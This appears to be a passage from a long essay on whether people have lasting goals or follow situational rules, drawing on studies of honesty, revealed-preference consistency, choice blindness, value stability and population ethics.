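Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave roughly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought no one would find out. They reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that a child's honesty in one kind of test only weakly predicted honesty in another, with correlations averaging about 0.2. Yet children who copied from an answer key tended to do so again when given another answer key months later, with a correlation of about 0.8. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of specific habits rather than a single inner quality.

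The rule view predicts that people will behave consistently within a setting but differently between settings. A boy who wants good marks would also behave this way. He copies from the answer key every time because it raises his mark, but leaves the coins on the teacher's desk because taking them wouldn't. He pursues marks consistently, even though a measure of honesty would rate him inconsistent. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Errors about Errors* (2002), added that the children may not have classified the acts as the researchers did. A child who pockets some loose change may think of it as finding money rather than stealing.

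Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) argued that the problem went well beyond honesty. He found that measures of a trait rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation, which is a weak relationship. If sociability scores on a questionnaire have a correlation of 0.3 with how much people talk at one party, and both follow a bell curve, then about 60% of the people in the more sociable half by questionnaire will also be in the more talkative half at the party, compared with 50% by chance.

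One common reply is that single acts are poor measures. We would not judge a student's knowledge of history by one question, and averaging many answers removes much of the luck. If single tests have a correlation of *r* with each other, the average of *k* tests has a correlation with the average of *k* similar tests of

*r*ₖ = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If single tests correlate at *r* = 0.2, the averages of two sets of nine tests should correlate at 1.8 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.69. Hartshorne and May's results are therefore compatible with some children being reliably more honest than others over a school year, although nobody could predict which of them would cheat on a given day.

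In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), William Fleeson had adults report several times a day, for two weeks or more, how talkative, hardworking and so on they had just been. A typical person's behaviour varied over two weeks about as much as people differ from one another. But each person's average was very stable, and averages from one half of the reports correlated at around 0.8 to 0.9 with averages from the other half.

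Averages like these restore the case for traits in a modest sense, but we can't tell from them whether people have goals. A man may be talkative on average because he wants friends, or because he spends four evenings a week in a pub where everyone talks. To tell which, we would have to see whether he becomes quiet after moving to a village without a pub, or looks for company another way, such as by joining a choir.

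### Seminarians in a hurry

For *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. Some were to speak about the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, and others about jobs for seminarians. They told some students that they were late, some that they were just on time, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

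Five of the 8 students with time to spare offered some help, as did 10 of the 22 who were on time and 1 of the 10 who were late. Students who were about to speak about the Good Samaritan helped more often than the others, 53% against 29%, but with so few people this could have been chance. The effect of hurry also rests on small numbers. If being late made no difference, a gap at least as wide as the one between the students with time to spare and the late students would still occur about 3% of the time.

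In *Behavior as a Function of the Situation*, David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted the effect of hurry in this experiment into a correlation of about 0.4, not much larger than the 0.3 that Mischel had considered disappointing for traits. Knowing that a seminarian is late helps us predict whether he will stop, but it leaves most of the difference between seminarians unexplained. Character may therefore also matter, though the experiment is often taken to show that only situations do.

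Darley and Batson's experiment may not count against lasting goals. A student who hurried past had the goal of reaching the talk, where someone was waiting for him. Darley and Batson suggested that some students were torn between helping the man in the doorway and helping the experimenter, as they had promised. People with two goals sometimes have to neglect one of them, so a student who neglected a stranger on his way to a talk may still go on to be a devoted minister for decades.

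However, Darley and Batson also counted indirect help, such as telling someone at the other building about the man. A late student could easily have done this once he arrived, and someone who wanted the man to be all right but couldn't stop should have thought of it. Nine of the ten late students gave neither direct nor indirect help. Darley and Batson thought hurry had kept some of them from realising that the man needed help, though they could see it when asked later. So they may have had the goal of helping people in trouble, but it didn't make them look out for such people when they were busy. This limits what lasting goals can do, because a goal can guide someone across situations only if she notices which situations it applies to.

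### If-then patterns

Mischel later came to think that the variation between situations was itself a stable part of personality. He and Yuichi Shoda set out this view in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995). Their main evidence came from a summer camp for children with behaviour problems, where observers had watched 53 children for an average of 167 hours each. The observers recorded how each child responded when, for example, another child teased him or an adult warned him.

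Two boys could be equally aggressive overall but in different situations. One might lash out when other children teased him but take warnings from adults calmly, and the other might do the reverse. Mischel and Shoda measured how far each child's behaviour was above or below the camp's average in each situation, then compared these profiles across two halves of the summer's observations. The average correlation was about 0.5 for verbal aggression, so many children kept their own pattern, but only about 0.2 for friendly behaviour.

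"If an adult warns me, I shout" has the form of a situational rule, but goals can produce if-then patterns too. A boy who wants the other children's respect fights when they tease him, because backing down would lose him their respect, and accepts warnings from adults, because doing so would not. Mischel and Shoda included goals among the causes of such patterns, along with people's expectations and the way they interpret a situation. To find out which explanation fits the boy, the counsellors could make fighting lose him respect, perhaps by getting the older boys he admires to laugh at anyone who loses his temper. He should soon find another answer to teasing if he cares about their respect, but go on fighting until he has slowly unlearned it if he only has the rule.

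### The argument against character

Some philosophers have drawn larger conclusions from these studies. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999) that there may be no such thing as character as people ordinarily think of it. On his view, we call someone callous for walking past a man in a doorway and overlook that the passer-by was late. John Doris took a more qualified position in *Lack of Character* (2002), accepting that people have narrow, "local" traits, such as being honest in exams, but denying that many have broad ones such as honesty or compassion. Both attacked the kind of ethics, going back to Aristotle, that tells people to become brave, honest and kind.

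One of the main experiments Doris cites has replicated poorly. Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) had a woman drop a folder of papers in front of people who were leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 who had just found a dime in the coin return, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who hadn't. But when Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) ran similar experiments, finding a dime made no clear difference.

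Defenders of character have replied that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so it is no surprise to find that most people lack it. Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), also objected that the psychologists looked for the wrong kind of consistency. They expected an honest or helpful person to act the same way everywhere, she argued, but Aristotle and others located virtue in how a person reasons about what to do, and good reasoning leads to different acts in different situations.

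This reply works better for goals than for virtues. A mother whose aim for twenty years is that her children should never be poor might spend little at the supermarket but freely on tutors, and be scrupulously honest with the bank but lie about her address to get her son into a better school. On tests of thrift and honesty she would look as inconsistent as the children Hartshorne and May studied, and Doris could fairly say that she has neither trait. Yet one goal explains all four acts and why they differ. Low correlations between acts that share a label such as "honest" are therefore evidence against broad traits but hardly any against lasting goals.

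The reply is too easy if we pick the goal after seeing the acts, since some goal will fit almost any four acts. To test it, we would have to ask the mother what she wants before we watch her, and predict from her answer where she will be honest and where she will lie. We would also have to compare her with other mothers at the same school gate. If they all lie about their addresses, even those who say they don't much mind which school their children go to, then her situation explains her lie better than her goal does.

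## Whether choices and stated values are consistent

For a mother's stated aims to help us predict where she will be honest and where she will lie, she must be likely to state much the same aims next month, and her choices must be consistent enough to serve one set of aims. Psychologists test whether people's answers are stable by asking the same questions again later, and economists test whether choices are consistent by changing prices.

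### Apples and bread

A shopper has £10 to spend on apples at £1 each and bread at £2 a loaf. She buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. The next day the prices have swapped, and she spends her £10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves.

On the first day, the second basket would have cost only 4 × £1 + 2 × £2 = £8, so she could have bought it and two extra apples. If she likes having more, she must have preferred the first basket, which she bought. On the second day, the first basket would have cost 2 × £2 + 4 × £1 = £8, so by the same reasoning she preferred the second. No utility function that values more of both goods can rank each basket above the other.

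A shopper violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if her choices reveal that she prefers basket A to basket B, but she then picks B when A would have cost less. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) explains that she reveals this preference directly if she picks A when she could have afforded B, and indirectly if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. The test assumes that more is better, as does *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001). Without that assumption, the shopper could be indifferent between the two baskets.

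If someone's choices satisfy GARP, she could have been maximising a utility function. People can fail the test because the function can depend only on how much of each good they get. If it could depend on whole histories, some utility function would fit any behaviour. Researchers usually score failures by how far they would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove the contradiction. The shopper could have bought the other basket with 80% of her money each time, so she scores 0.8. Someone with no violations scores 1.

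### How people do on the test

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test on a large scale, with 1,182 Dutch adults in an online panel making 25 choices each. For each choice, participants divided points between a blue and a red account, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them, chosen with equal probability. The exchange rate between blue and red points changed from one choice to the next.

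Only 22.8% of the participants never violated GARP, but 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for counting someone as roughly consistent. The average score was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, who averaged 0.659 and all violated GARP. Most real participants were therefore far more consistent than the simulated people, but they didn't quite behave as if they had a single utility function.

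The scores seem to reflect something outside the game, since among households with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth. Participants under 35 averaged 0.920 and those over 65 averaged 0.843. The older participants' lower scores probably come from slips or difficulty with an unfamiliar task on a screen, rather than from a loss of goals.

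Andreoni and Miller tested generosity in the same way. They had 176 students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. A token might be worth three points to the student and one to the stranger, or the other way round, so students sometimes gave up more points than the stranger gained and sometimes fewer. Only 18 students violated GARP, and only 3 of them scored below 0.95. Of simulated students who chose at random, 78% violated it in the version with eight budgets and 95% in the version with eleven.

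Many of these students' choices also fit a simple rule. Forty kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same payoff, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. The students were volunteers from economics courses, and economists tend to treat consistency as a norm. People may be less consistent when choosing among more goods. According to Andreoni and Miller, a study by Mattei with eight goods and twenty budgets found that 30–50% of participants made inconsistent choices.

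### Soldiers and civilians

Moral judgements can pass the test too. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 Americans how a country that was certain to win a war should end it. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if the country does not bomb civilians. Bombing makes the enemy surrender sooner, so about six fewer soldiers die for every four civilians killed. Participants could spare all the civilians, minimise total deaths, or choose something in between.

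Each participant judged 21 such scenarios with different numbers, then judged all 21 again in a version that changed who had wanted the war. Most participants (71%) chose at least some compromises. Between 71% and 78% never violated GARP, depending on the version.

| Study | What people chose | Never violated GARP | Random choosers who never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 25 divisions of points between two accounts | 23% | None |
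| Andreoni and Miller | 8 or 11 divisions of tokens with a stranger | 90% | 22% with 8 budgets, 5% with 11 |
| Guzmán and colleagues | 21 ways to end a war | 71–78% | About 1% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty. The Dutch participants could choose any point on a line, whereas each war scenario offered two to seven options.

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average answers. If *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved, the rightness of an outcome is approximately

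√(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*)

where *α* is the weight on civilians. This weight was 0.61 when the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers, and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Suppose that each civilian killed saves two soldiers. The formula then implies saving about 56% of the soldiers at risk if neither group wanted to be involved, about a third if the soldiers volunteered, and about two-thirds if the civilians were in favour.

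Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a ranking of outcomes on the spot and uses it to find the best option, and that the ranking then fades. They infer that the ranking is temporary because 78% of participants changed their answers when the facts about willingness changed. But someone with a lasting concern for people who never chose to be in danger should also treat conscripts and volunteers differently. Asking the same people about the same conscripts a month later would be a better test of whether the ranking is temporary.

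The results caused a dispute about how people reach such judgements. The psychologist Joshua Greene had proposed that people treat killing innocent people as forbidden because of an emotional alarm, and use slower reasoning to count the lives saved. Guzmán and colleagues took this to mean that people would switch between the two extremes and never compromise. Greene replied that his theory allows compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answered that the theory still can't explain compromises that are consistent with each other. Careful reasoning seems unlikely to explain them either, since a participant might have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons to avoid contradicting herself.

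Guzmán and colleagues accept that three inflexible rules would also pass the test, namely always sparing the civilians, always minimising deaths, and switching from one to the other at a fixed exchange rate. They say that no inflexible rule can produce consistent compromises, but this seems too strong, because the rule "spare half the civilians" does so without any weighing of lives. If there are *C* civilians at risk and each one killed saves *k* soldiers, sparing *c* civilians saves *k*(*C* − *c*) soldiers. The product *c* × *k*(*C* − *c*) is largest when *c* is half of *C*. Someone who always spares half therefore chooses exactly as if she were maximising that product, and she would pass the test apart from rounding. The average participant did not follow this rule, but saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

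### Prices that contradict choices

All these tests ask the same kind of question over and over. People look much less consistent when researchers change the kind of question.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many students chose the safer bet but then asked for more money to sell the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

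Suppose a student values the risky bet at $6 and the safe one at $4, but prefers the safe one when she has to choose. If she will buy and sell at those prices, a trader can sell her the risky bet for $6, let her swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for $4, leaving her $2 poorer and with no bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected that the psychologists' experiments were at fault, but they still found reversals after trying various improvements, including real money.

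The usual explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they set a price and on the chance of winning when they choose. If so, these students had no fixed rate for trading a better chance against a bigger prize, but they may still have had the goal of making money. When Chu and Chu (1990) put people through trading loops like the one above, reversals soon became much less common, as we would expect of people who dislike losing money.

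An irrelevant number can affect how much people say they would pay. For *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

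However, more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. The digits affected the general level of their prices but hardly affected which of two similar products they valued more. This limits what we can learn from GARP, because someone who settles on an arbitrary value in the first round and sticks to it for the rest of the session will pass, even though a different starting number might have led her to a quite different value.

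Later studies mostly found weaker effects. Bergman and colleagues (2010) replicated the influence of the digits but found it smaller among people who did better on a test of cognitive ability. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Few people have a lasting goal that determines what they would pay for something like a trackball, and irrelevant numbers do seem able to influence prices, especially when people have little idea what a thing is worth. But the effect is probably smaller than the original experiment suggested.

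### Defending an answer one never gave

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in a park in Lund, Sweden, a survey on a clipboard. The participants rated how far they agreed with twelve moral statements, some about general principles and some about current controversies. When they turned the page over the back of the clipboard, glue pulled off the wording of two statements and exposed new wording with the opposite meaning. The ratings did not change, so someone who had agreed that an act can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now seemed to have agreed that such an act is wrong.

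The researchers then asked the participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. On at least one reversed statement, about half (53%) argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Participants missed about a third of the reversals even when their original rating was at the extreme end of the scale.

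A participant might have trusted the page more than her memory, since surveys don't normally change after they're filled in, or she might have misread the statement the first time. Either would explain why she accepted the answer as hers, but not how she could so easily give reasons for it. The reasons must have come from something other than a settled conviction on that question. They resemble the explanations that split-brain patients invent, although these participants had intact brains. In a later study of political attitudes, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people who had defended a false answer moved towards it, and that some of the shift remained a week later.

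However, nobody acted on these opinions. A woman who misses the switch in a statement about harming the innocent might still refuse to hurt anyone. Choice blindness is therefore strong evidence that defending a value fluently doesn't prove someone holds it, but weaker evidence that people have no values. To learn more, we could switch answers about something people have worked for. After two years of resits, Ruth would probably notice if her answers were switched to say that she never wanted to be a doctor.

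### Is there anything underneath?

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues that we have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and values that our answers report. When someone asks what we want, he thinks, the brain improvises an answer so quickly that it seems to have been there all along. He compares us to characters in novels. Anna Karenina has no motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote, and Chater thinks a real Anna would have had no deeper motives either.

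Chater argues that people still remain recognisably themselves because they improvise from precedent, much as judges decide a new case by looking at old ones. A man who was generous last week is more likely to be generous today, because he remembers it or has formed the habits of thought that went with it. This is close to Leibo and colleagues' theory, in which each episode becomes a precedent for later actions.

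One reply is that an answer we work out on the spot can still come from something lasting. If someone asks me for 17 × 6, I probably don't have the answer stored, but I will say 102 today and next year. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of preferences, which they think people construct from reasons and values. On their view, a woman may have no preference between two flats until she sees them, and then choose the one near her mother because she cares about her mother.

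Another reply is that the experiments mostly concern preferences we would expect to be unstable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. They accept that people often form a preference in response to a question, and that the answer depends on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price. But they also cite research in which people keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, and describe abstract values as relatively persistent. They also report that choosing something changes how much people like it mostly when they were unsure beforehand.

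The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson (2008) objected that researchers who look for influences on choice will naturally find them, and may overlook preferences that show up only when people try the thing itself. A salesman may talk someone who has never slept on a firm pillow into buying one, so the preference she states in the shop is constructed. After a week she knows whether she likes the pillow, and that reaction comes from sleeping on it rather than from the sales pitch.

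These replies show that Chater's conclusion goes beyond the experiments, but stable choices can't easily refute it, because he can attribute them to precedent. Suppose a father has turned down three jobs abroad to stay near his children. Both views predict that he will turn down a fourth. If the children move to Canada, his precedents still favour staying at home, but his goal favours leaving. If he starts looking for work in Toronto, Chater could say that the father is following the precedent "stay near the children", but a precedent that is defined only by a result is hard to tell from a goal.

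### Changing one's mind about waiting

If people have lasting goals, their preferences shouldn't reverse just because time passes. Suppose that in March Tom prefers £110 on 8 June to £100 on 1 June, but when he can choose again on 1 June, he takes the £100. Many economists expect this kind of reversal because they think people give special weight to rewards they can have immediately.

To check, researchers have to ask the same people again when the time comes. Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and Marco Airoldi did this in *Four Days Later in Cincinnati* (2012). They found that people who changed their minds were about as likely to become more patient as less. In *Escaping Paternalism*, quoted at length on the economics website Econlib, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman add that a large majority of people in this research did not switch at all, whether their first choice was patient or impatient.

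Yoram Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) separates two reasons why Tom might switch. He might always want money more when he can have it at once, or something might have changed between March and June, such as his boiler breaking down. We can tell which by also asking him in March to choose between £100 that day and £110 a week later. If he takes the £100 then too, he probably has a weakness for immediate money. If he chooses to wait in March but not in June, his circumstances or tastes have changed.

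Halevy found that at least half of his participants were consistent over time. About half of the inconsistent ones treated immediate and distant choices alike when he asked about both on the same day, so something other than the delay must explain their inconsistency. (Rizzo and Whitman say that only 10% of Halevy's participants were inconsistent, which is a stronger claim than Halevy makes in his own summary.) Someone who changes a decision because the boiler has broken can still have the same goals, so a count of reversals exaggerates how often people lose their goals.

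Money may also be too easy a test, because people don't consume it directly and a person with savings need not spend a payment on the day it arrives. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week, then came back with the snacks and let them choose again. Many who had picked a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one. These workers were hungry and looking at chocolate, and Scott Alexander would presumably say that they had an urge to eat it but not a goal of getting it.

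When people do discount distant rewards unevenly, they may be misjudging time rather than changing what they want. Rizzo and Whitman cite a study in which a year seemed to people only about 35% longer than three months, though it is four times as long. The Econlib post accepts the finding but says it only adds another kind of irrationality. That may be right, but someone who misjudges how far away 2030 is can still have a goal for 2030.

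### The same dilemma again

In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Erik Helzer and colleagues tested people twice on moral dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save several. People who were more willing than others to make the sacrifice the first time were mostly still more willing the second time. This is evidence of stable differences between people, but their ranking could stay the same even if everyone's answers shifted in the same direction.

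In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10–18% of the time on average. Someone who answered by coin toss in every session would change more than twice as often. Answers were less stable when participants found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

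These answers are stable enough to rule out the idea that people make up their moral views entirely afresh each time, but the stability has at least three possible explanations. A participant may want to save as many years of life as possible and work out which patient has more years to gain. She may have the rule "choose the younger one". Or she may remember her earlier answer and not want to contradict it. To separate the first two, we could tell her that the younger patient has an illness that will kill him within a year whoever gets the kidney. She should then switch to the older patient if she cares about years of life, but not if she has only the rule.

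### Values that last for years

The longest-running evidence concerns broader values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten values that people in very different cultures seem to recognise, including security, tradition, benevolence, achievement and stimulation. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, people who value tradition highly tend to value stimulation less.

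These values are fairly stable. Michele Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed young Italians through their twenties and found that those who cared more than their peers about a given value at 20 mostly still did at 28. Moving to another country is a harder test. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues followed people of Finnish descent who migrated from Russia to Finland, and found that some of their values shifted after the move and later partly shifted back. If the rule view were right, we would expect people's values to move towards those of the people around them and stay there. The partial return fits somewhat better with the idea that people carry their values with them, although it may also have happened because the upheaval of moving had ended.

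But Schwartz's questionnaires may not measure goals. One widely used version describes a person, for instance someone who thinks it important to be rich, and asks, "How much like you is this person?" That is nearly the same as March's question "What kind of person am I?" A man could give the same answer on the questionnaire for thirty years because he has a stable picture of himself, whatever he does about money.

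Gregory Maio and James Olson (1998) also found that people often have few reasons ready for values such as helpfulness. Asking people to think of reasons changed how important they said the values were. This is what we would expect if people had accepted the values as obvious truths and had never been asked to defend them.

Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with their conduct in *Values and Behavior* (2003), using reports from the people themselves and from others who knew them well, such as partners. The relationship between a value and the behaviour that expresses it was strong for stimulation and tradition; moderate for hedonism, power, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction; and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

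Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure may explain the difference. If a neighbour asks for help moving a sofa, most people will help, whether or not they care much about benevolence, because it is expected. Nobody expects them to go skydiving, so those who go are mostly people who want excitement. If this is right, situational rules govern much of the behaviour that everyone expects, and personal values have more influence where there is no rule. The weak link for benevolence would then mean that the value makes little difference on ordinary occasions, even if it matters a great deal when nobody is asking for help.

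People may also hold their values sincerely but find them hard to act on, since they carry out only about half of what they intend. To tell sincere values from mere self-description, we could look at people who have just stopped facing social pressure to act on their stated values. Suppose a man who rates benevolence highly moves to a city where nobody knows him or asks him for anything. If he looks for someone to help, he had more than a rule about helping neighbours when they ask.

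### Consistent without a goal, inconsistent with one

A participant in the Dutch experiment who put every point in the blue account would have scored a perfect 1, because she would have chosen like someone who wants as many blue points as possible. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so she had no reason to prefer blue points, and in many rounds she would have gotten more points by putting everything in the red account.

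To detect such people, Choi and colleagues paired each choice with its mirror image, in which the two colours swap places, and tested all 50 choices together. Someone who cares only about money should treat the colours alike and so should still pass. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 people put nearly all their points in the same account every time, but many others sometimes put more points in the account where the same budget gave them fewer.

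This correction works because the researchers could assume that participants wanted money and did not care about the colour of an account. For gifts to strangers or deaths in a war, nobody can say in advance what people ought to want, so a fixed rule is much harder to distinguish from a considered preference. A rule can even make people look more consistent. Choi and colleagues note that participants may adopt a simple rule because the task is complicated, and that their choices may then not reveal their actual preferences.

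Conversely, someone with clear goals can fail the test because of a small mistake. Guzmán and colleagues simulated copies of participants who had never violated GARP and changed one of each copy's 21 answers at random to mimic a slip. Only about 39% of the copies still had no violations. When a choice is hard, people may also use a shortcut that serves their goal well on average but occasionally produces inconsistent choices.

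People can make inconsistent choices and still get what they want. Rizzo and Whitman describe a study by Berg and colleagues in which 881 people made forty choices between sooner and later payments. The people who contradicted themselves earned substantially more than those who didn't, because many of the consistent people were impatient throughout.

To find out whether a consistent person has a goal, we therefore have to change what her usual choice achieves. Take one of the students who always gave a stranger and herself the same payoff. Before the next round, we tell her that the stranger has already received $10 from someone else, then give her another $6 to divide. If she wants their totals to be as close to equal as possible, she should now keep all $6. If she still divides it equally, she may be following a rule to split whatever she is given, or she may think the other $10 shouldn't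 affect her choice. We could ask her which, but her explanation might be unreliable, since people in a park in Lund easily explained answers they had never given.

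## Moral judgement about distant futures

A habit of sharing since childhood could explain why a student splits money with a stranger. But nobody has practised deciding how many people should be alive in ten thousand years. A goal such as reducing suffering still applies to that question, whereas rules such as "keep your promises" and "help the person in front of you" may not apply, or may favour different futures.

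Remote cases therefore test moral judgement much as a closed bridge tests a driver, but they test only goals that are supposed to cover every outcome. Ruth, for example, can want to be a doctor all her life without having any view about the year 12,000.

### Where moral views part company

Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain, and she can't learn from these cases which of the measures the word refers to. Two people who learned the word this way will agree that Costa Rica is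 happier than North Korea, and may never notice that they would disagree about whether Costa Rica is happier than Finland.

Alexander thinks we learn morality in the same way. People of almost every moral outlook approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor, so in daily life people rarely have to find out which outlook they have. He compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's railway, where a passenger can take any train between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on the other side of the map. With unlimited power, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin and a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns for ever, and each would be appalled by the other's result.

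This kind of disagreement isn't evidence that people lack goals, since the utilitarian and the believer could each have a definite one. Alexander's claim about a single person, himself, is more relevant. He says his moral intuition is to follow all the lines at once, so wherever he ends up beyond West Oakland, he is horrified at how far he is from one of the others.

One reader objected that someone without a real moral system should be indifferent to both extreme futures. Another reader, gjm, replied that horror at these futures may be an immediate reaction that the person does not accept as her considered judgement. For example, she may recoil more from killing a cute animal than an ugly one, but decide on reflection that cuteness is irrelevant. She may therefore feel strongly about both futures and still have no considered judgement about which is better. This seems right, and it means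 the strength of people's reactions to remote cases tells us little about whether they have a goal that covers those cases.

### Adding up welfare

We can quantify the divergence by comparing two standards for judging a population, total welfare and average welfare. On the scale used here, 100 is a superb life and 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A town of 10,000 people with an average welfare of 60 can build either a clinic or a car park. Either would attract a few newcomers, but the clinic would raise welfare more, so it does better by both standards.

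*Was lockdown life worth living?* describes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that we can use for the vast case. Population B is twice the size of population A, and each of its members has about two-thirds as much welfare. B's average welfare is lower, but its total is about 2 × ⅔ = 4/3 of A's. Suppose we repeat this step, doubling the population and cutting everyone's welfare by a third each time. After *n* steps, the average is (2/3)ⁿ times the original and the total is (4/3)ⁿ times the original. Ten steps give 1,024 times as many people, each with less than 2% of the original welfare, and a total about 18 times as high.

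| | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10,100 | 63 | 636,300 |
| Car park | 10,050 | 61 | 613,050 |
| Population A | 10 billion | 90 | 900 billion |
| Ten steps later | 10.24 trillion | 1.6 | 16 trillion |

If a mayor has chosen clinics over car parks for thirty years, we can't tell from her record whether she is pursuing total welfare, average welfare or neither. She may not know, because she has never had to choose between total and average welfare.

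Both standards have consequences that most people dislike. By the total standard, the trillions of barely worthwhile lives are better than ten billion superb ones, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) give an example against the average standard in *Population ethical intuitions*. If ten people are in misery, at −100 each, adding an eleventh at −89 raises the average from −100 to −99. By that standard, creating someone who suffers terribly improves the world.

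### An ethics with gaps

Richard Ngo thinks we should not expect to find a standard without such consequences. He calls this *moral indefinability*, meaning that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every dilemma while also being simple, precise and free of arbitrary exceptions. His main reason is that ethics evolved to help our ancestors coordinate. It gave them intuitive responses to certain kinds of events rather than a complete procedure for making decisions. Many selection pressures shaped these responses, and some pulled in opposite directions. We therefore can't assume that general principles built from them will give consistent answers to problems much larger than any our ancestors faced.

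Most of us think that killing children is terrible and that not having any is fine. Yet many of us think that human extinction would be terrible even if it happened only because people stopped having children. It is hard to find one principle that explains all three judgements.

Ngo also points out that our concepts have vague boundaries. Nobody can say exactly where tables end and desks begin, and he doubts we will ever find precise criteria for when someone is bored or contented. A person who wants future people to be contented may therefore want something that is clear in most cases and undefined in others.

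The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks. We didn't evolve a procedure for multiplying nine-digit numbers either, but we have extended what we know about small numbers to numbers of any size. Ngo could reply that the rules of arithmetic allow only one such extension, whereas we could naturally extend our judgements about towns using either total or average welfare. That reply depends on examples like Parfit's rather than on evolution.

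Some philosophers hope to fill the gaps in ethics by asking what we would want after long reflection. Ngo answers that we could idealise a person in many ways, which might lead to very different moral beliefs. He adds that his idealised self might agree with him that ethics has gaps. He still has a moral aim, which is for there to be lots of good things in the world, and he thinks we can move towards it without defining those things exactly or trying to get as many as possible.

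### Can intuition handle unfamiliar cases?

If evolution gave us responses only to certain kinds of events, we need to know when to distrust them. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Joshua Greene (2014) argues that we should do so when a moral problem is unfamiliar, meaning one "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". He says it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our automatic reactions to such problems to be reliably good, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning. Greene thinks this favours certain forms of consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results.

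The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, has a higher opinion of intuition. He argues that people learn about right and wrong with the same general abilities they use to learn about the physical world, which do much more than store reactions. His favourite example is a resting rat whose brain replays routes through a maze, including some the rat has never taken, and begins to construct shortcuts. Railton thinks people similarly build models of what actions lead to and how they affect others, and can apply these models to new cases.

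On Greene's account, moral intuition is more like repeating previously rewarded choices in the two-step task, while on Railton's it is more like planning. If Railton is right, our intuitions could reflect a goal, such as other people's welfare, even when we can't put that goal into words.

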